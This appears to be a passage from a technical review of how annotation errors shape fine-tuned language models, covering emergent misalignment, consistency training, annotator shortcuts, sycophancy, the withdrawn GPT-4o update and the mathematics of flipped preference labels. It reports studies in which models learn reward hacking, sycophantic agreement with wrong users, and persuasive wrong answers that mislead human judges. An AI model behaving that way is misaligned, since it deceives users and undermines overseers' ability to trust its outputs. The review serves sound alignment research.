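Attempts to replicate emergent misalignment in 2026 had mixed results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate depends on the dataset, the model and the judge's scoring threshold, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

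An average rate can also hide when a model misbehaves and which examples are responsible. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations gave misaligned answers when its opening instructions resembled the coding data, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. Standard tests without those instructions can miss the problem. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one selection of 5% of the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. The number of errors in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much they will affect answers to other questions.

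### Consistency without correctness

Developers can also fine-tune a model to answer more consistently by using its own answers as labels. This consistency training needs no human annotators, but it can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one otherwise. If a developer retrains it on the majority vote of three samples, and the model fits those labels perfectly, the wrong answer's probability rises to 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 0.648. After three rounds, it is about 0.80. Response consistency has then risen from 0.52 to 0.68, while precision has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20. If the model had started out wrong 40% of the time, the same procedure would have improved both.

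In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to have a particular fault. In five of the methods, the faulty model then labelled new prompts itself, for instance by generating three answers and keeping the one it gave the highest average probability. The other two methods penalised differences between the model's responses, or its internal activity, on two versions of a prompt. Africa and Mani compared how often the fault appeared before and after consistency training.

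| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 175 | 63% |
| Reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 174 | 25% |

The sycophantic models show that correct labels can also have a bad side effect. Africa and Mani trained them on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the response confirmed it. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the models still confirmed it 77.6% of the time on average. Either agreeing with the user or checking the arithmetic would have produced the responses in the training data.

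Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from one response to the next and strengthens those that are stable. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. This fits the majority-vote calculation, but other results fit less well. Choosing among more candidate answers did not steadily strengthen the effect, and training on a single unselected answer often worked as well. In a control experiment, training on each prompt's most likely answer reduced reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged. Selecting or revising answers may therefore be what strengthens sycophancy, though Africa and Mani note that the control also used a different temperature.

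The two methods that penalised inconsistency reduced reward hacking the most, by averages of 55 and 49 percentage points. But the resulting models scored only 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25%, so they may have cheated less partly because they had lost most of their ability. The results also depended on model size. At 70 billion parameters, the self-labelling methods did not reduce reward hacking in any of ten runs, and the average rate rose by 23 percentage points.

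The most surprising result came when Africa and Mani replaced some of a model's own labels with labels from another model. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward-hacking fault, and the table shows how its reward hacking changed after training.

| Source of the replacement labels | None replaced | A quarter replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | −19.5% | −27.8% | −39.0% |
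| 70-billion-parameter model | −24.9% | −11.7% | −2.4% |

Labels from the weaker model helped, while those from the stronger model hurt. Africa and Mani offer several possible reasons, including that the larger model's answers were too unlike what the smaller one would write. They infer that developers who are unsure of label quality may do better with a weaker annotator.

The evidence for that advice is thin, since the experiment covers one model and one fault. The paper also describes the weaker annotator as the instruction-tuned model in the main text but as the base model in the appendix. The table's units are unclear. Its stated baseline of 22.78% can't fall by 39 percentage points, so the figures must be relative changes or refer to another baseline. The two entries in the "None replaced" column should describe the same training, yet they differ by 5.4. The opposite trends are larger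 than that gap and may well be real, but the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to choose annotators.

### Deliberately bad data and careless annotators

Most of the emergent misalignment experiments used answers that a model had deliberately written to be wrong. Careless annotators instead produce mostly right answers, with errors that have many causes. If 10% of the answers in a dataset are wrong, a generally competent adviser who makes mistakes 10% of the time fits the data better than either of the two imaginary advisers. Such an adviser has no reason to recommend robbing a bank.

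Wang and colleagues trained models on real human errors, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1% for every dataset. Models trained on bad human data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good human data, and the feature linked to questionable characters was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the human datasets, models trained on the rewritten versions were more coherent and less misaligned, so unfamiliar writing may have caused much of both problems.

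This is reassuring, but it isn't a strong test. The incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that passed the coherence check may have seen little of the data. The researchers say they can't rule out emergent misalignment from human datasets, especially more clearly malicious ones.

Errors from careless annotators are also not always spread evenly. Suppose 5% of a dataset is wrong because one annotator answered every question about medication incorrectly. That is far below the 25% at which OpenAI saw broad misbehaviour with health advice, but a model could still learn to behave like a bad adviser whenever a prompt resembles those questions, much as GPT-4o misbehaved when its instructions resembled the insecure coding data.

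The research on unknown facts applies more directly to everyday labelling. Becker and colleagues used demonstrations that volunteers had written in good faith, yet the model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the knowledge-dependent claims in them. More careful fact-checking by the annotators would not have solved this, because the problem depends on what the model knows as well as on whether the label is true.

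## What models learn when annotators take shortcuts

An annotator has to read the whole article to check that a summary is accurate, but can check in a few seconds that the summary's sentences appear in the article. If many annotators make only the quick check, their preference labels contain a systematic error, and reinforcement learning then trains a model to write whatever passes that check. OpenAI seems to have had this problem in a 2019 summarisation project. In a second project a year later, it supervised its annotators much more closely.

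### Summaries that copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators from the company Scale AI chose the best of four summaries at a time. Under their short guideline, which did not mention copying, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text.

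The team collected most of these labels online, with annotators judging the policy's latest summaries while it was still training. The team retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in. This required a very fast turnaround, and quality control suffered. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the team might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's labels.

After training on 60,000 labels, the models were what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though they had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Annotators preferred their output to summaries written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries even more often, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

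Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the guideline asked for accuracy. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model had made only accurate statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained only on human-written summaries did so in 8 and 19. But accuracy doesn't explain why annotators liked copied sentences so much more than summaries written by people. The researchers therefore suspect that some annotators checked mainly for copying because it let them work quickly. They inferred this from the results and did not observe how the annotators worked.

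The agreement figures in the paper's appendix support this suspicion. On the Reddit task, two annotators chose the same summary 46% of the time and two researchers did so 61% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. If annotators and researchers had the same standard and made independent errors, the agreement between them should fall between the other two figures. For errors spread evenly over the wrong options, the amount above chance is the geometric mean of the other two amounts:

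√(21 × 36) ≈ 27 percentage points, or about 52% agreement.

The actual figure was 14 points lower than predicted. On another task, in which annotators chose the happiest continuation of a story, the same calculation predicts that annotators and researchers would agree 47% of the time, and they agreed 44% of the time. So the Reddit annotators seem to have shared a standard that the researchers didn't hold, whereas the annotators on the story task may just have been inconsistent.

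This evidence has weaknesses. The figures for researchers have a margin of five points either way, and the paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between annotators and researchers on the Reddit task. That number is probably a mistake, since it matches the appendix's figure for two annotators. If it were correct, most of the discrepancy would disappear.

Scale's quality control could not easily have caught a shared shortcut. It tested freelance annotators on items where several trusted annotators had already agreed, so a freelancer who had taken the same shortcut as them would have passed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shared working conditions may give many annotators the same bias.

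### Closer supervision

For the second project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which left time to check the work. New annotators practised on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of them immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison. Annotators also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

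The two projects' agreement rates are not directly comparable because Stiennon's annotators chose between two summaries rather than four, which changes how often they would agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this difference.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | Ziegler and colleagues | Kappa | Stiennon and colleagues | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
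| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two annotators | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, so the judgments were probably about equally hard. But agreement between annotators and researchers more than tripled. (The 72% comes from the whole training set, on which annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time.) These figures show that the annotators had learned the researchers' standard, but the researchers could have passed on blind spots of their own.

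The resulting models wrote better summaries. Annotators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from demonstrations. A 6.7-billion-parameter model received the top score of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the human ones. In Ziegler's study, annotators preferred the copying model's summaries to human ones 96% of the time, but the researchers did not trust those annotators' judgment.

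The larger of Stiennon's two models also copied slightly less after reinforcement learning. The overlap between its summaries and the posts, measured in pairs of consecutive words, fell from 48.9% to 46.0%. In the smaller model the overlap rose from 49.0% to 53.3%, so better labels did not entirely remove the tendency to copy.

The better labels may not explain all of this, because much else changed between the projects. Stiennon's models were larger and had more modern pretraining. The team also filtered the Reddit posts for quality, set a shorter length limit and changed the algorithm. Most importantly, reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to summarise from demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues had tried that too, with their own annotators, and the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. The starting point alone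 could therefore account for much of the drop in copying.

The labels in the first project still appear to have been at fault. Its annotators preferred the copying model to the one that started from demonstrations for 80% of posts and 74% of articles. The model that started from demonstrations copied less even though the annotators' preference for copying had not weakened.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that a preference for copied text can be reasonable. Their well-trained annotators gave the first three sentences of news articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the human summaries 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the score for the copied sentences to 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases in which annotators had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The news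 sites had written these summaries as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. The 84% preference for copied news in the first project may therefore have partly reflected sound judgment. The Reddit result is harder to explain this way, because Stiennon's annotators gave copied opening sentences poor scores there.

At least one shortcut, favouring longer summaries, remained despite closer supervision. The summaries became longer as well as better, and length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its counterpart trained only on demonstrations. The larger reward model had learned to favour length more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the edited version about 76% of the time, while the reward model chose it no more than 66% of the time.

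### How optimisation amplifies a shortcut

A mild preference among annotators can become a nearly universal habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward, the ideal outcome of training is

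π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)),

where β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to π₀. An undesirable trait becomes more common exactly when responses that have it carry a higher average value of e^(βr) than those that don't.

Suppose a model copies 10% of the time and its copied and paraphrased summaries are equally good. If annotators choose the copied summary 70% of the time, a reward model that fits their labels scores it ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of copying by (7/3)^β. The table shows how often the model copies after training, both in this case and when annotators only slightly prefer copying.

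| β | Annotators choose copying 55% of the time | Annotators choose copying 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 21% |
| 5 | 23% | 88% |
| 10 | 45% | 99.8% |

Ziegler and colleagues used settings that correspond to a β of 10 for news and about 33 for Reddit. They also rescaled the rewards, and real training only approximates the ideal outcome, so the table illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict their results.

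Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. A developer could estimate the 70% preference to within about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons, and to within about 0.5 with 10,000, but both estimates would measure what annotators choose rather than what the guideline asks for. A majority vote among three such annotators, judging independently, would raise the preference to 78%. Random flips are less harmful in this respect, because they shrink the difference in reward between good and bad responses without favouring a particular kind of bad response. In the first OpenAI project, a model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 for only 40% of Reddit posts, although this comparison is noisy and the larger set helped on news.

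Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation can amplify a bias but not create one, and that it has little effect on a model that almost never varies its behaviour. These points don't seem to explain why starting from demonstrations reduced copying, because before reinforcement learning, Ziegler's two starting models copied the first three words of a Reddit post about equally often, 1.3% and 1.5% of the time. Perhaps the model trained on demonstrations was less likely to copy the rest of the sentence after those words, or had better alternatives to copying.

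An accident at OpenAI showed how thoroughly a model can learn from a wrong reward. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories cheerfully, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 100%. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for departing from the original model, and the text remained fluent. Because the guideline told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving annotators a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

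### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Copying is easy to see, but training may also teach a model to hide its mistakes if annotators judge answers by how convincing they sound. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with questions about long passages and with programming problems. One model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote a program for each programming problem.

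Wen and colleagues used three rewards. One came from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The third was for programming. People in a pilot study had judged programs by running an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated this shortcut by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

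They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 answers from each model before and after reinforcement learning, with a bonus for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program. In all three cases, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

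| Reward used in training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

For the first reward, people did worse than chance after the model was trained. They tried at least as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

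The models had learned to avoid the signs of error that people look for. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave its mistakes away. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more plausible evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test a student wrote.

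Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The time limits applied only to the people who measured the effect, not to those whose verdicts were used for the first reward, so labels can reward persuasion even when annotators aren't rushed. But three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and readers with more time might have caught many of the errors. Both models were also small by current standards, and a stronger model might more easily produce correct answers or convincing ones.

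### Answers that agree with the user

When an annotator can't check a claim, an answer that confirms what the user believes may seem better than one that contradicts it. Preference labels could therefore be a source of sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

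Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the persuasive responses, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction did explain the user's error, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human annotators, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Hiring more annotators with the same knowledge would probably not be enough for such questions.

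Using this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be its only source.

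In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions. They distinguish between a model deferring to a claim in the question and abandoning its answer when the user objects.

Deference was already present after pretraining. Every pretrained model favoured an answer more when the prompt attributed it to someone, and the shift was larger for a professor than for a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly changed the size of these effects rather than their order.

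Models learned to abandon answers largely in training after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while released models abandoned more than half of those they had held least firmly. Models switched more often when the user suggested a different answer. Those with any training after pretraining then switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the original question included the same suggestion, they changed their answers only 12% to 52% of the time.

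In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only by SFT backed down most often, and DPO, which uses preference labels, reduced this behavior. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage. Demonstrations can evidently teach a model to back down, and preference labels can reduce or increase this tendency depending on what they reward. Other researchers disagree about the cause. Yao and colleagues cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that backing down increases mainly at the preference stage, and Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that small pretrained models already back down about half the time. Yao's main tests covered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

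Sycophancy also makes a model less consistent, because two people with opposite beliefs can get opposite answers to the same question, even if each gets the same answer every time.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

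The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These users were in effect annotators without a guideline, and a thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was pleasant to read. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

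The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI has since said that this was the wrong decision and that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

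The user trial was weak evidence because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that measures what they like. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly warned in 2019 that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same annotators who had trained it. They published samples of their models' output so that readers could judge for themselves.

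## How random errors in preference labels reach the model

Random labeling errors, unlike shortcuts that annotators share, mainly narrow the gap in score between good and bad responses. The effect calculated for ideal conditions is smaller than the losses researchers find in experiments.

### How flips shrink differences in reward

Researchers call the formula that links reward scores to annotators' choices the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If Δ is the difference in reward between two responses, an annotator picks the better one with probability

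P = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Now suppose that annotators reverse a random share ε of their choices. The label then favours the better response if the annotator picked it and didn't slip, or picked the other one and did:

P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

If random errors flip a label with probability ε, the probability P that the label favors the better response can't exceed 1 − ε, however much better that response is. The reward model fits the labels it gets, including the flipped ones, so its fitted reward difference between the two responses is ln(P / (1 − P)), which can't exceed ln((1 − ε) / ε).

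Take Δ = 3 and ε = 0.16, the flip rate implied by the 73% agreement among OpenAI's annotators. Without flips, the better response wins 95.3% of comparisons. With flips it wins 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.953, or 80.8%, which corresponds to a fitted difference of only 1.44. The ceiling is 1.66. (The example slightly overstates the damage, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for some disagreement between annotators, and the 16% counts that disagreement again.)

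| True difference | Fitted difference, 16% flips | Fitted difference, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 1.66 | 0.41 |

Random label flips shrink small reward differences to about 1 − 2ε times their true size, where ε is the flip rate, and shrink large differences much more. When 16% of labels are flipped, a response 6 points worse than the best one loses barely more reward than a response 3 points worse. A reward model trained on such labels would penalise a dangerous answer only slightly more than a sloppy one.

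Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *ROPO* that the same limit applies to DPO, which uses the policy's own probabilities instead of reward scores. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the limit by training a reward model on a single pair of responses with one correct ranking. When they flipped 20% of the labels, the fitted probability settled at 0.8, and when they flipped 40%, it settled at 0.6.

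### From the reward model to the policy

Reinforcement learning ideally multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, here e^(r/β), and rescales the results, as in the earlier calculation for copying. This β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it is the reciprocal of the β used for copying. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by Δ, the odds in favour of the better one become e^(Δ/β). The table shows what happens when the true difference is 3.

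| Flip rate | Fitted difference | Precision, β = 0.5 | Consistency, β = 0.5 | Precision, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.998 | 0.995 | above 0.999 |
| 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.946 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.876 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.975 |

At β = 0.5, flipping 16% of the labels raises the share of responses in which the policy gives the worse answer from 0.25% to 5.4%. Precision and consistency fall together, as expected with random errors. A weaker penalty hides nearly all of this damage. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, precision is still 0.975 even with 40% of the labels flipped. But a weak penalty also amplifies any shortcut in the labels, so lowering β is a risky way to compensate for flips.

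If every label has the same probability of being flipped, and that probability is below one half, the flips don't change which response scores higher, because the observed probability that a response is preferred still rises with Δ. At exactly one half the labels contain no information, and above one half the ranking reverses.

### Flips that depend on the item

The ranking is sure to be preserved only if the flip rate is the same for every comparison. Suppose a correct fact is worth 3 points of reward and a friendly tone is worth 1. Annotators never misjudge tone, but they flip 40% of the comparisons that depend on a technical fact. The reward model then learns a reward of 1 for friendliness and 0.37 for correctness. A friendly wrong answer scores 0.63 higher than a blunt correct one, when it should score 2 lower. At β = 0.5, a policy choosing between the two would give the wrong answer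 78% of the time, compared with 2% under clean labels.

In this example, most annotators judged each kind of comparison correctly, and each mistake was random. The error is still systematic because mistakes are more frequent on some subjects than others. If annotators got a kind of comparison wrong more than half the time, the reward model would also rank those responses in the wrong order when they were otherwise identical.

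Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested label flips that depend on the item. They wrote a rule to calculate each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, then reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest probabilities. They used DPO to train Pythia-1B, a small open model, on HH_Golden, a set of dialogues in which the preferred response is usually much better than the rejected one. The table shows how often the trained model ranked new, correctly labelled pairs in the right order, and how often a judge preferred its responses to those of the SFT model.

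| Share of labels flipped | Correct rankings | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

At every level, the share of correct rankings is close to 100% minus the flip rate. This is the expected result if the model had learned the rule behind the flips and applied it to new pairs, which it could not have done with uniform flips because they follow no rule.

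### Gao and colleagues' simulated annotators

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early study of how flipped preference labels affect a finished model. It begins with error rates collected from earlier papers.

| Who or what chose | Task | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (general questions) | 19–37% |
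| Language models as annotators | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| | Anthropic's dialogues | about 30% |
| | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |
| | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

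Later papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, cite this work for the claim that 20% to 40% of real preference labels are wrong. But only the first row is about human annotators, and the rates depend on the reference labels that define a wrong choice. Two sets of labels that each have independent errors in 16% of items would disagree on 27% of items, so a comparison with imperfect reference labels can make an annotator look much less accurate than they are.

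For the experiment, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true answer to every comparison. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on real preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A much smaller model, T5-Large, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. Three kinds of simulated annotator then labelled the pairs:

- The random annotator reversed a fixed share of the correct labels.
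- The stochastic annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model with all reward differences divided by a constant, which the researchers adjusted to get the error rate they wanted. It was more likely to make mistakes on close pairs.
- The Gaussian annotator added a random error to each response's score before comparing them, which also led to more mistakes on close pairs.

The researchers trained T5-Large on these labels using DPO with β = 0.5, and measured how often its responses scored higher than those of the SFT model. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, with win rates above 50%, but made it worse when half were wrong.

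The three simulated annotators did similar damage at the same error rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters more than its type, but this holds only for the types they tested. All three annotators picked the better response more often than not, whatever its content, and none of them relied on a shortcut or was weak in a particular subject. Xu's results suggest that errors from shortcuts or weak subjects behave very differently.

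Two standard ways of preventing overfitting did not help. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model sometimes lowered the win rate further, and so did more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Discarding close pairs, meaning those with a confidence of 0.8 or less, removed more than half of the data but consistently improved the results for the stochastic and Gaussian annotators. It didn't help against random flips, which are equally common in close and clear pairs. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and a real developer would not have that model.

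### Why flips do harm even when the ranking survives

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that random label flips can damage a reward model's ranking of responses in practice, although uniform flips leave the ranking intact in the ideal calculation. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. For each prompt, an SFT model wrote 20 responses, the reward model picked the best one, and GPT-5 compared it with the SFT model's ordinary response. The pick depends only on the ranking, so smaller reward differences alone should not have affected the results. But the average win rate across two models and two datasets fell from 76.0% with no flips to 71.6% with 20% flips and 61.5% with 40%. In the worst case, Qwen-3-1.7B trained on dialogues with 40% flips, the picks won only 43.9% of comparisons.

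This is probably because the reward models had too little data to recover the ranking. A flipped label cancels a correct one, so each comparison carries less information. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that a method that corrects for flips needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data to reach the same guaranteed performance as DPO on clean labels, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped.

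| Flip rate | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Increasing the share of flipped labels from 20% to 30% roughly doubles the data needed, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it. This could explain why Gao's win rates fell slowly at first and then steeply.

Some tasks tolerate more flipped labels than others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, describe each prompt by the vector a model computes for it, and assume that prompts with opposite correct answers form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until the share of flipped labels reaches a threshold. More data moves this threshold closer to 50%. Near 50%, the error rises roughly linearly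 towards chance. If the clusters overlap, accuracy falls much sooner.

To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge statements about two attitudes an AI might have. Statements about willingness to make acausal trades were well separated in the model's vectors, while statements about a desire to remove safety precautions were not. As the theory predicts, accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates for the first set than for the second. The version already trained to follow instructions separated both sets better and was more robust to flipped labels, while a smaller 3-billion-parameter model did worst, so the same labels can be adequate for one model and too noisy for another.

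The theory covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, before the model has fitted the data closely. It also measures only whether a model ranks two given answers correctly, while a model that writes its own responses can make more kinds of errors.

### Losses that correct for flips

Researchers have changed the DPO loss in several ways to make it less sensitive to flipped labels. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the labelled choice. Ordinary DPO minimises −ln p, which pushes the model towards each label in proportion to 1 − p. The push is strongest when the model disagrees with the label, which is most likely when the label is wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that DPO may therefore amplify errors.

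**Label smoothing**, or conservative DPO (cDPO), treats every label as if it had a chance ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) ln p − ε ln(1 − p).

Label smoothing stops the model from becoming too certain about any pair. But if the labels already contain flips, smoothing in effect flips them a second time. In the example with a true difference of 3 and 16% flips, smoothing reduces the fitted difference from 1.44 to 0.89.

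**Robust DPO (rDPO)**, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) ln p + ε ln(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε).

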